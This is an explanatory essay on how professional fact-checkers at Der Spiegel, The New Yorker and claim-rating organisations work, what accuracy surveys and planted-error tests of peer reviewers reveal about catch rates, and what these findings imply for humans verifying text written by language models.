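# What measured error rates in professional fact-checking imply for verifying AI-generated claims

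## What fact-checkers do and how their error rate is defined

Fact-checking means comparing the statements in a text with evidence to find out whether they are true. It became a separate job in the 1920s, when *Time* and *The New Yorker* set up the first fact-checking departments (Graves and Amazeen, 2019, *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*). Newsrooms, companies and public bodies now also publish or act on text from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and often rely on a person to read it first and remove the errors. That stage, including any software the person uses, is the verification layer, and the work is similar to what magazine fact-checkers have done for a century. The layer's value depends on how many of the wrong statements the person finds.

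A language model learns from a very large body of text which strings of words are probable. Where a fact follows no pattern, as with a stranger's birthday, a false date can be as probable as the true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that fits its training text well will make some errors of this kind even if that text contains none. It also argues that the usual tests reward guessing, because "I don't know" scores nothing and a guess sometimes scores a point. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

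### Two jobs with one name

Graves and Amazeen distinguish internal fact-checking, which happens before publication, from external fact-checking, which happens afterwards and in public. In pre-publication checking, a checker goes through every claim in a text. A claim here is a single statement that evidence can show to be true or false, so one sentence may contain several. In claim rating, an organisation chooses a statement that somebody else, often a politician, has made and publishes a verdict on it.

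Claim rating is newer than pre-publication checking and now more visible. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* lists 443 active fact-checking projects, with fact-checkers working in 116 countries. Pre-publication checking has always been rarer outside magazines, and it has shrunk at magazines too. *Time* and *Newsweek* both closed their checking departments in 1996. In a 2006 survey of 259 German newsrooms, only six reported having a department that checked their articles for accuracy, according to the proceedings of a 2010 fact-checking conference in Hamburg, published by the German journalists' association Netzwerk Recherche.

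Fact-checkers choose which claims to check. Staff at the American site PolitiFact search speeches, advertisements and social media posts for statements that rest on a verifiable fact, and select the most newsworthy because they cannot check them all (Adair, 2013, *Principles of PolitiFact*). A writer researches the statement and recommends one of six ratings, from True down to Pants on Fire, and a panel of at least three editors decides. Researchers at Full Fact, a British organisation, follow a similar process. They ask the person who made the claim for a source, gather their own evidence, and publish after a second researcher has reviewed the article (Full Fact, *How we fact check*). Full Fact (2025) says its team can check only a tiny fraction of what politicians and the media put out, so it favours claims that are prominent, often repeated or likely to do harm.

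A person who checks model-written text is doing the older job, checking a draft. Raters start from a statement that has already drawn attention, and their main difficulty is deciding what verdict it deserves. A checker starts from a page of statements, most of them probably true, and has to find the false ones. Raters typically fail by publishing a verdict that other people dispute, while checkers typically fail by approving or passing over a false sentence without anyone noticing. Graves and Amazeen report that studies of whether different rating organisations reach the same verdict on the same claim have come to widely varying conclusions. Whichever conclusion is right, agreement between raters can't be used to estimate how many errors a checker misses on a full page.

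In one respect, though, raters are closer than Full Fact to the position of someone checking AI-generated claims, because they usually work without the claimant's notes. Full Fact can at least ask the claimant where a figure came from. A person can ask a language model the same question, but the reply is more model-written text that needs checking too.

### How Der Spiegel checks a manuscript

In 2010 about seventy people checked facts at the German newsweekly *Der Spiegel*, in what Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside the World's Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010) took to be the biggest department of its kind. They specialise by subject, and the checker for medical stories used to work as a doctor. The author hands over a finished story together with the research behind it. From there the written guidelines, which Netzwerk Recherche reprints, lay down a fixed course:

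1. The checker reads the manuscript and underlines every checkable statement about a thing or a person.
2. Each underlined statement gets a standard mark for right, wrong or not ascertainable. Right statements get a tick. Corrections go into the margin in red, and the checker has to give a source for any correction of fact.
3. The checker looks for other sources than the author's, and better ones where they exist. A statement counts as verified only when a reliable source or an expert has confirmed it.
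4. Checker and editor meet to settle the final version. The checker must raise every contradiction and every statement that resisted verification. The editor can refuse a change, and the checker then marks it "n. ü.", short for the German for "not adopted".
5. The editorial staff enter the agreed changes, and the checker goes over these again, along with anything else that has changed in the meantime.

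Janssen, who ran the department, writes in *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting* that checkers judge a fact both on its own and in context, as far as time allows, and that the department has shorter checklists for urgent work. This account describes the rules and comes from the person responsible for them, so practice may differ when the department is busy.

The underlining matters because it forces the checker to make a decision on each statement, including those that read well. Arno Nehlsen, who headed the checking department at the magazine *GEO* until 2009, says in the Hamburg proceedings that checkers there in principle research everything afresh, not just what looks odd. Someone who checks only the odd-looking statements in a model's draft is likely to miss false ones that read fluently.

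The "not ascertainable" mark is also useful for checking model-written text. If a model invents a report and attributes a figure to it, a checker may find no document that either supports or contradicts the figure. Under *Der Spiegel*'s rules, that statement cannot count as verified, and the author must be told about it. A checker who can only mark statements right or wrong is more likely to let it through.

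The final recheck is needed because a correction can introduce new errors. The risk is greater if the person fixing a draft asks a model to rewrite a whole paragraph to correct one wrong date, since the model may alter statements that had already passed.

### The New Yorker's telephone calls

*The New Yorker* had sixteen checkers in 2010, including the head of the department, Peter Canby. Canby told the Hamburg conference that American magazines had two traditions. At *Time* and *Newsweek*, researchers helped reporters put their stories together and sometimes did interviews. At *The New Yorker*, checkers stayed out of the writing and checked the details of the completed manuscript. On paper, the routine looks much like the German one. Williams (2020), in *How fact-checking and reporting mix*, quotes a former checker, Alexandra Schwartz, on underlining every fact in a proof and crossing each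 one out with a squiggly line once it was confirmed.

The biggest difference is that checkers at The New Yorker telephone the writer's sources. Writers hand over their notebooks, tapes, transcripts and sources' numbers. On the call, checkers go over the substance of a quotation without reading out the wording, because people who hear their own words often want to take them back. The magazine began to insist on seeing notes only after a long libel case over allegedly fabricated quotations ended in 1994. In *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, a 2002 lecture, Canby describes the ideal as using the notes and also calling the source, since notes can be wrong.

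At *Der Spiegel*, a checker needs the author's permission before contacting a source who is the subject of the article, although Janssen says that in practice checkers often do speak with sources. The checkers also help with the research. Axel Pult, then deputy head of the department, told Columbia Journalism Review that roughly the same people work as researchers from Monday to Wednesday and as checkers on Thursday and Friday. Pult saw no conflict of interest, reasoning that the author brings in plenty of new material and the checker has had time to choose the earlier sources well. This defence is reasonable in the ordinary case but weaker when the chosen source is itself mistaken, because the checker who chose it has little reason to doubt it.

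Someone checking AI-generated text, like a fact-checker at *The New Yorker*, receives a finished draft they didn't write. But the AI-generated draft comes without a reporter's notes, and there is often nobody to call. The checker has to rely on documents, so *Der Spiegel*'s way of handling them is the more useful example.

### Twenty minutes on coffee

Klaus Falkenberg, one of *Der Spiegel*'s checkers, gave a worked example for the Hamburg proceedings. An author had written that coffee was the world's second-largest commodity market after oil. The author had taken the claim from a newspaper article, which was not an original source.

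Falkenberg first searched the magazine's digital archive and found 29 articles containing the same claim, none of which gave a source. Wikipedia had a narrower version, that coffee was the second most valuable commodity *exported by developing countries*, and credited it to a trade journal article by Mark Pendergrast. Pendergrast had pointed to three bodies: the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN trade conference UNCTAD, and the International Coffee Organization. The coffee organisation's website had a third version, that in many years coffee had been second only to oil as a source of foreign exchange for developing countries, but the site listed quantities and no values.

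According to the Food and Agriculture Organization's database, world trade in raw coffee came to 13.6 billion dollars in 2007, less than trade in wheat, soya, wine, maize or chicken. UNCTAD's figures showed that the version of the claim about developing countries had not been true for years. Falkenberg then checked the one reading that might still have made the superlative true, trading on commodity exchanges, and found coffee contracts in eighteenth place for 2007. He classed the sentence as false, and it was cut from the manuscript. The search took 20 minutes and required no database fees.

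If Falkenberg had checked only whether other publications agreed, the archive would have turned up 29 that did. None of them traced back to any data, so they added almost nothing to the single newspaper article the author started with. A language model could easily repeat the same sentence, since training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, as Kalai and colleagues observe, and this one had long been in circulation.

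More sources sometimes help. The head of checking at the magazine *Stern* told the conference about an article that relied on a respected biographical archive to say that the industrialist Giovanni Agnelli had served a term in the Italian parliament. Press reports from the time didn't mention this, and the member of parliament was his brother Umberto. Counting sources would have caught this error, but it would have given the wrong answer about coffee. In both cases the checker found the right answer by asking what the people behind each source could have known.

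### Putting numbers on a checker

These accounts explain how checkers work, but none gives a success rate. Stating one requires some definitions, which the table applies to an invented text of 200 claims.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming error rate | The share of claims that are wrong before anyone checks them | 5%, so 10 errors |
| Coverage | The share of claims that somebody actually checks | 80%, so 160 claims, with 8 of the errors among them |
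| Catch rate | Among the wrong claims checked, the share that the checker flags | 70% of 8, so 5.6 errors |
| False alarm | A correct claim that the checker flags as wrong | Depends on the checker |
| Remaining errors | Wrong claims still in the text after checking and correction | 4.4 |

The last row follows from a short formula:

remaining errors = claims × incoming error rate × (1 − coverage × catch rate)

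With the numbers above, the average number of errors left in such a text is 200 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.70) = 4.4. The checker catches 70% of the errors in the claims they examine, but 44% of all errors remain. Of the 4.4, 2 are in claims that nobody checked and 2.4 are in claims the checker examined and passed. A perfect checker with the same coverage would still leave 2 errors, and the same checker with full coverage would leave 3.

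Pre-publication checking is supposed to cover everything, but at 20 minutes a claim, 200 claims would take about 67 hours. Most claims are easier to check than the one about coffee, but even large departments can't keep up with the volume. *Der Spiegel* now publishes too many articles a day to check them all, according to Online News Association's *Case Study*. Its checkers have built a prototype in which AI models extract the factual statements from an article, search for evidence and give each statement a confidence score. People then investigate the statements with low scores. If they check only those, they will miss any false statement that gets a high score.

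The formula simplifies by assuming that wrong claims are as likely as others to be checked. A checker who is good at spotting suspicious claims will check more of the wrong ones than this assumes, and one who skips whatever sounds confident may check fewer. The formula also assumes that every flagged error leads to a sound correction. *Der Spiegel* has a "not adopted" mark because editors sometimes refuse corrections, and it does a final recheck because corrections can go wrong.

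The formula leaves out false alarms, but they matter to anyone who pays for the checking. In the example, 190 claims are correct and the checker looks at 152 of them. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of those, the author receives 7.6 false alarms alongside 5.6 real errors, so more than half of the queries waste time. An author who accepts a false alarm may also replace a true statement with a false one. A catch rate is therefore of little use without a false-alarm figure, because a checker could catch every error by flagging every sentence.

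Newsrooms that keep records mostly count corrections. A student who went through one issue of *Der Spiegel* in 2008 counted 1,153 changes by the checking department, including changes to spelling and style. The count is evidence of a lot of work, but it isn't a catch rate, which is the share of errors that checkers caught. Nobody can calculate that share without knowing how many errors the manuscripts contained, and nobody knows. For example, a text marked with seven corrections may have contained 10 errors, in which case the checker caught 70% and missed 3, or 35 errors, in which case the checker caught 20% and missed 28.

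In a 2002 lecture, Canby described spending two months with a colleague checking excerpts from *A Bright Shining Lie*, Neil Sheehan's book about the Vietnam War. They worked through 25 filing cabinets of sources and found nothing to correct. Canby credited Sheehan's accuracy, and was well placed to judge it after two months with the sources. But a count of zero corrections can't by itself distinguish a text with no errors from a checker who missed them all.

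Mistakes found after publication are not enough to calculate a checker's catch rate. Canby told the Hamburg conference that an issue of *The New Yorker* typically contained one or two small mistakes, but such a count can include only those that a reader or colleague happened to notice. Calculating a catch rate requires someone to know where the errors are independently of the checker, which nobody does in ordinary editorial work.

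## What newsroom records show about errors found and missed

### One issue of Der Spiegel

A 2008 student thesis counted 1,153 changes by *Der Spiegel*'s checkers in a single issue. Leaving aside spelling and style, it lists 559 errors and 400 imprecisions. It rates more than 85% of these as relevant or very relevant. That rating was the checkers' own opinion, according to Martin Welker, a journalism professor who summed up the Hamburg conference for Netzwerk Recherche.

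The writers considered these manuscripts finished, often after the checkers had helped with the research. Almost a thousand problems in one issue is therefore a useful warning about how much competent, well-supported writers get wrong. The count alone doesn't give the error rate before checking, because that also depends on how many claims the issue contained. The rate would be 5.6% if there were 10,000 claims and 2.8% if there were 20,000.

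The checkers proposed about 1,400 changes in total. Editors adopted just under three quarters as proposed and about 15% in substance. They rejected one in eight, or roughly 175. Some rejections must have been right, because checkers raise false alarms and editors may reasonably prefer their own wording. Others probably left a real error in the magazine after a checker had pointed it out. The thesis figures don't separate the two kinds, so either could be the majority.

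Flagging an error doesn't remove it. If a checker catches 70% of the errors in a text, and the person responsible for the text accepts seven out of eight correct flags, only about 61% of the errors are removed. An organisation that lets the person responsible for a model-written draft overrule the checker should expect some flagged errors to remain and should record the rejected flags, as *Der Spiegel* does with its "not adopted" mark.

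A count of corrections, such as these 559 errors, doesn't show what share of all errors the checkers caught. Even a large count doesn't rule out a serious failure, since the same department passed stories that the reporter Claas Relotius had partly invented.

### The mistakes that readers notice

Peter Canby estimated that a typical issue of *The New Yorker* contains one or two small mistakes, counting only those that came to the magazine's attention. If its manuscripts started with as many errors as the hundreds in *Der Spiegel*'s and only two survived, the checkers would have caught 99.6% of them. The rate would be lower if other mistakes reached print unnoticed.

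Canby's count includes a mistake only if someone who knows the right answer notices the error and tells the magazine, and someone there agrees. Readers are good at catching errors about common knowledge. Canby told the Hamburg conference about a cartoon in which two penguins say they prefer to be called Arctic Americans. Numerous readers wrote in angrily to point out that penguins live in the Antarctic. Far fewer people could tell that a profile gives the wrong year for someone's first job. Often only the subject and a few relatives would know, and they may not report it.

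The magazine had also become less well equipped to hear from readers. The person employed solely to answer their queries had left, and the work had largely fallen to Canby. He said the magazine fixed most mistakes online "without fanfare", typically with an asterisk, and that it had a "dangerously high reputation" for accuracy. His estimate is best read as a minimum.

### Asking the people in the story

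Researchers can find more of the remaining errors by sending a published story to someone who appears in it and asking what is wrong. The American researcher Mitchell Charnley did this in 1936 with 1,000 newspaper articles, and the people in them found errors in 46%. Scott Maier and Philip Meyer later ran the largest survey of this kind. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated it in those two countries and compared the results with those from 14 of the American papers in Maier and Meyer's survey.

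The researchers collected signed articles from the front page and the local, business and lifestyle sections of regional dailies. They picked one main source for each article, such as an official or a business representative, and sent that person the article with a questionnaire. The form listed types of factual error, such as a wrong name or date, and types of what the researchers call subjective error, which is technically correct but misleading information. Sources ticked any errors they found and rated their severity from 1 to 7.

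| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Articles sent out | 4,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replies | 3,287 (68%) | 504 (50%) | 154 (15%) |
| Articles with a factual error | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% | 22.1% |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| Wrong numbers | 12.9% | 12.4% | 14.9% |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 12.9% | 13.6% |

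The percentages in the lower rows are shares of the articles for which a source replied. Subjective errors appeared in 46.5% of American articles and 55.5% of Swiss ones, about as often as factual errors. The most common subjective complaint was that the article left out essential information.

Because many people didn't reply, the true shares could be lower. Even if everyone who ignored the questionnaire had found nothing wrong, which is an extreme assumption, 33% of articles in the United States and 30% in Switzerland would still have a factual error. The same assumption would lower the Italian figure to 8%, so the Italian survey is weak evidence by itself, and Porlezza and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

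Even if half of all articles contain an error, the share of individual claims that are wrong can be much lower. Slate gives the raw counts for ten of the American papers. Sources for about 2,480 articles replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors, or roughly one per article. If a local news story contains 40 checkable claims, which is only a guess, about 2.6% of the claims were wrong. Most of the errors were also minor, with an average severity of 2.8 out of 7 in the American survey and 2.5 in the Swiss one.

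### How far to trust the sources

The method's weakness is that sources are judging coverage of themselves and have an interest in how they come across. Misquotation, which is at or near the top of the list of errors in every country, is also the error they are most likely to claim when they regret what they said. They rarely blame themselves. American sources attributed an error to misinformation from the source in about 1% of stories, and to the reporter not understanding the subject in about 26%.

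Earlier studies reviewed by Porlezza and colleagues show that sources' judgments are an imperfect measure of error. In a 1982 study by William Tillinghast, sources found errors in nearly half of all articles, but the reporters often insisted that their work was accurate. Tillinghast concluded that much of what people perceive as error is a difference of opinion. William Blankenburg found in 1970 that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally, so friendliness can lower the error count.

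Sources also miss errors. A council official can check the paragraph about the council but may not know whether the article gives the right age for a shopkeeper quoted further down. Because each article went to only one source, mistakes about everybody else in it could easily go unnoticed.

As part of a 2009 study of Irish newspapers, researchers checked 54 items themselves rather than relying on sources to report errors. They found at least one error in 29 of them, or 54%. This is close to what the surveys of sources found, which makes it hard to dismiss those results as the complaints of touchy interviewees. But the sample is small, and the similar totals don't prove that sources and researchers would have marked the same errors.

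These surveys measured the errors left after ordinary editing, not after review by a fact-checking department. In the United States, ordinary editing traditionally meant that at least two full-time editors had read the story, while in Europe it usually meant that reporters had read each other's work. Editors who read for sense and style do remove errors, but they apparently leave about one per article that a person with first-hand knowledge can identify. This is a reason not to count a general read-through as a check when planning a verification layer.

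### Few errors lead to a correction

Maier then checked how often the ten newspapers had corrected the errors. Sources had found factual mistakes in 1,220 stories, and the papers had published corrections for 23 of them, just under 2%. No paper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories, according to Slate.

Maier's first explanation, in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, is that only about one in ten of the sources who found an error had told the newspaper. Many thought the mistake was too small to matter, and others thought a correction would do little good or feared that the paper would retaliate. Sources for 130 of the stories said they had informed the paper, but these complaints led to only four corrections. Maier also cites survey research in which most American newspaper editors and reporters said that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

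A published correction is thus the last step in a sequence, and errors drop out at each stage:

published corrections = remaining errors × share noticed × share reported × share the publisher accepts and corrects in public

Publishers with the same correction rate can differ widely in accuracy, so the rate alone is not a way to compare them. For example, a publisher that makes a mistake in 1% of its articles and corrects all of them would have a correction rate of 1%. So would a publisher that makes a mistake in 20% of its articles and corrects one in twenty of those.

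Changes in the later stages can also affect the number of corrections more than any change in accuracy does. After National Public Radio, the American broadcaster, adopted a vigorous policy of finding and correcting mistakes, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. Its journalists' error rate had surely not risen twentyfold. *The New York Times* published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate attributes much of the rise to the paper's invitations to report errors by email and on a free telephone line. That is plausible, but the count alone can't rule out a real increase in mistakes.

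In *Beyond compliance*, Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026) examined the websites of all 62 members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. These organisations mostly rate claims, and the network's code requires them to correct every mistake they know of except typing and grammar errors.

Between January 2024 and mid-October 2025, the 62 organisations published 490 corrections. Nineteen organisations (30.6%) published none. The median rate was fewer than one correction per hundred fact-checks. In a random sample of 299 corrections, 57.1% were factual updates that left the verdict unchanged, 21.4% concerned spelling or style, and 18.7% changed the verdict or the method behind it. If that last share holds for all 490, about 92 corrections changed a verdict or method, an average of about 1.5 per organisation in nearly two years.

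Some of these organisations may well be very accurate. Many have a second person review each article, as Full Fact does, and a team that publishes only a few articles, all on easy claims, could go two years without a serious mistake. But an organisation's corrections page would also be empty if it never looked for mistakes, or if it changed the text without saying so. Brautović and colleagues say their figures describe how openly fact-checkers correct errors, not how many they make. Of the sampled corrections, 37.5% didn't explain what caused the error or update, which makes it harder to learn from the mistakes that are found.

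A count of corrections made soon after publication will miss those that appear later. More than a third of the sampled corrections appeared within 24 hours of the original article, but about a quarter took a week or more, and some took several months.

A company that judges its checking of AI-generated text by the number of complaints has the same problem. It may be worse off than a newspaper, because an internal report or product description often has no interviewee who would recognise a mistake, and its readers may be reading it because they don't know the subject.

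### How often claim raters agree

All these counts depend on someone being able to tell which statements are wrong. Two organisations that rate claims sometimes publish verdicts on the same statement, and comparing those verdicts is a way to test this, though the results look contradictory at first.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes, an American site best known for investigating internet rumours. They collected 22,349 articles published between January 2016 and August 2022 and used software to find claims that both sites had covered. For 749 Snopes claims there was a match at PolitiFact. The two sites gave the same rating to 521 of these, or 69.6%. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed:

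- In 98 pairs the sites were using different scales. Snopes has labels such as "Satire" and "Miscaptioned" that PolitiFact lacks.
- In 59 they emphasised different parts of the claim. Both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise in 2022, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" over "False" because office budgets had gone up.
- In 57 the software had paired claims that were similar but not the same, for example that five people, or only one, had died in the Capitol riot.
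- In 13 Snopes had called a claim unproven and PolitiFact had called it false, a difference the researchers put down to timing.
- One pair was a genuine contradiction.

The contradiction concerned a 2014 column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose his citizenship and be deported. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that Carson wanted this for illegal immigrants who vote. Snopes rated it "Mostly True" because it took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because it thought the word could cover any American.

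The impressive figure of one conflict in 749 depends on the researchers' decision not to count differences of emphasis as conflicts. A reader who sees "Unproven" on one site and "False" on another might count that as a conflict. The two sites also don't work in isolation. In one of the 13 timing cases, about whether the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine shortly before a heart attack, PolitiFact published three days after Snopes and cited the Snopes article. When one rater has read the other's work, their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

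Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False". An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put their agreement at 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Lim considered that much too low by social science standards for two people coding the same material.

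### Selection and scales

Much of the difference between these findings comes from which claims the researchers could compare. Lim found that both organisations had checked only about one statement in ten. Wikipedia's *Fact checking* counts 1,178 checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the *Post*, with 77 statements in common. A few hard-to-rate half-truths can shift the result considerably in a sample that small. The statements Lim compared also came from politicians, who have reasons to speak ambiguously, whereas Snopes checks many internet rumours, some of which are simply true or false, such as a rumour that a celebrity has died.

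*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two organisations as Lim, but on statements Donald Trump made during his first term as president. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse, 77.4% were also in the *Post*'s database. The overlap was far larger than in Lim's study because the *Post* had set out to record every false or misleading claim Trump made, and recorded 30,573. Markowitz and colleagues also looked for 100 of PolitiFact's checks elsewhere, and found that Snopes had covered only 8 and FactCheck.org 21. The fact-checkers did not disagree about whether any of those statements were true or false.

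For statements that both PolitiFact and the *Post* rated, the correlation between the two scales was 0.45, where 1 would mean they moved exactly together. The organisations agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", its most severe rating, but the *Post*'s Pinocchio ratings were scattered almost at random for those PolitiFact rated "Half True". The *Post* gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because he had once received an award for donating land.

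Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers agree almost completely on whether a statement is true or false, and differ mainly on how false it is. The study's design makes this agreement look somewhat stronger than it should, because the *Post*'s database contained only statements it considered false or misleading. If the *Post* had checked one of PolitiFact's 513 statements and found it true, the statement would not have been in the database, and the researchers would have counted it as a difference in selection rather than a disagreement. They did check the reverse case, and found only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated "True" or "Mostly True" in the *Post*'s database. This supports their conclusion, although they searched for exact wording and could have missed paraphrases.

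The cleanest way to remove the effect of selection is to give several fact-checkers the same material. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professionals researched the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Separately, 1,128 members of the public rated the articles from the headline and opening sentences alone. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of laypeople matched the professionals' ratings about as well as the professionals matched one another. Professional ratings therefore vary even when everyone starts from the same list. Consistent with this result, the American journalism institute Poynter (2017) describes assigning a rating as an editorial method, not a scientific one.

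### What counts as a correct answer

Fact-checkers agree often enough on plain matters of fact that one answer can be treated as correct. If a model-written report gives the wrong year for a merger, two competent checkers with the same documents will nearly always say so. Checkers agree less often when the verdict depends on what a phrase means, how much an omission matters or which evidence was available that day. More research would not have settled what Carson meant by "anyone", and a correct verdict of "unproven" can be out of date within days when new evidence appears.

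Leaving out such claims because they are hard to score would be a mistake, since the people who answered the newspaper surveys minded misleading statements more than factual errors. In the American data, the severity of subjective errors correlated with a story's credibility at −0.62, compared with −0.46 for factual errors.

A catch rate can change considerably depending on whether disputed claims count as errors. The four researchers in the Markowitz study each checked ten of Trump's statements without looking at published fact-checks. They all agreed on eight, but on the other two, one researcher found the evidence too ambiguous to call the statement false. If a text has ten supposed errors and two are disputed in this way, a checker who flags six of the clear errors and neither of the disputed ones has a catch rate of 60% counting all ten, or 75% counting only the eight clear ones.

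## What tests with planted errors show

Newsroom records don't contain the total number of errors in a text, but a tester who plants errors knows how many there are to find. If a checker flags 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%. The tester can choose errors that nobody would dispute, such as a wrong year. The tester can also count false alarms if someone has already checked that the rest of the text is correct.

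When a checker misses an error, a test like this can't show whether they examined the sentence and passed it or never examined it. Most published results are therefore coverage multiplied by catch rate. A calculation of remaining errors that uses one of these results as the catch rate should set coverage to 100%, because otherwise it counts the skipped sentences twice.

### No published test of fact-checkers

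No one appears to have published a planted-error test of magazine fact-checkers, copy editors or newspaper proofreaders. The share of errors they catch, which is the central number for the profession, has not been measured.

The closest newsroom study counted printed corrections instead of planting errors. According to the American Press Institute, Justin Martin and Ralph Martins of Northwestern University in Qatar examined five newspapers that had outsourced their copy-editing, including the *Hartford Courant* and the *Toronto Star*. The worry was that editors elsewhere would miss mistakes that someone with local knowledge would catch. But printed corrections are weak evidence of how many mistakes the editors missed.

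Any estimate for fact-checkers has to come from studies of people who do related work. Researchers have planted errors to test peer reviewers (the scientists who assess a paper before a journal publishes it), proofreaders and ordinary readers. A separate audit examined the work of people who checked short claims against Wikipedia.

### Peer reviewers at the BMJ

The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, tested its own reviewers in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). The researchers took three published reports of randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. The trials covered topics such as medical records, so that reviewers from any specialty could follow them. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper.

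About half of the reviewers invited agreed to take part, and 607 entered the trial. They had three weeks to review each paper and received the journal's usual guidance but no pay. They knew that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers then counted how many planted errors each review mentioned, and their counts agreed closely.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. Part of the rise is probably due to weaker reviewers leaving the trial. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. Some of those who continued had also received training before reviewing the later papers.

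In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers found only 2.58 errors on average, so they must have found the other eight only about a quarter of the time. Schroter and colleagues particularly warn editors against relying on reviewers to detect errors about a study's context.

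Haste doesn't obviously explain the missed errors. Untrained reviewers spent about 108 minutes on a review and trained ones about 117, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis. A better explanation, which Schroter and colleagues acknowledge as possible, is that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting the paper. If so, the figures understate what those reviewers could have found. But reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than those who did.

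Reviewers also varied a great deal in how many errors they found. Between 418 and 522 of them examined each paper, and the standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors, according to the review article *Keep calm and carry on*. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. The extra variation suggests differences in skill or effort, so an organisation with only one or two checkers can't assume they are average.

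### Two earlier experiments

An earlier study found a similar result to the *BMJ* trial. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues put eight errors into a paper that the same journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors, or 25%. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference. A group that didn't know it was in a study didn't score significantly differently from the others either, which makes it less likely that the artificial setting explains the low scores in the later trial.

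William Baxt and colleagues published a similar test the same year, using an invented trial report with ten major errors. The 203 reviewers who assessed it for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* found about a third of these errors.

Godlee's reviewers missed three quarters of the errors, but 84% of the reviewers found at least one. Discovering that a text is unreliable is much easier than finding every error in it. A checker who catches 30% of errors may be good enough for an organisation that can discard a bad draft and start again, provided that bad drafts contain many errors. The same checker would be a poor choice for correcting a draft that has only two or three.

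### What training changed

The *BMJ* researchers randomly assigned their reviewers to three groups before sending out the first paper. After the reviews of that paper came in, one group attended a full day of training in what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another received a package to work through at home, and the control group got nothing. The second paper arrived two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

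| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 | Major errors found in paper 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 of 9 (24%) | 2.71 of 9 (30%) |
| Training day | 2.96 of 9 (33%) | 3.18 of 9 (35%) |
| Home package | 3.14 of 9 (35%) | 3.37 of 9 (37%) |

On the second paper, the trained reviewers found up to one more error than the control group. By the third paper the gap had narrowed, mainly because the control group had improved. Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent, because the difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for each reviewer's first score and the number of comparisons.

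Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, is slightly more favourable. It includes one trial that measured error detection, with 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained ones found 2.7. These figures match those in the third *BMJ* paper when its two trained groups are combined. The gain of 0.55 errors has a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.90, so some benefit may well have lasted. But the gain is about six percentage points, and Cochrane has low confidence in it. Even the best-performing group missed more than 60% of the major errors.

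Training had a clearer effect on the reviewers' verdicts. The second paper was bad enough to deserve rejection, and 92% of the home-package group and 84% of those who attended the training day recommended rejecting it, compared with 76% of the control group.

Reviewers' opinions of their training were a poor guide to its effect. About four in five reviewers who had either kind of training expected their reviews to improve. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (Wong, Strowd and colleagues, 2017) describes a smaller trial in which 78 junior neurologists reviewed a series of papers with ten planted errors each. Half of the doctors were assigned mentors. The mentored doctors felt they understood research methods better, but their test scores and the quality of their reviews were no better than the other group's.

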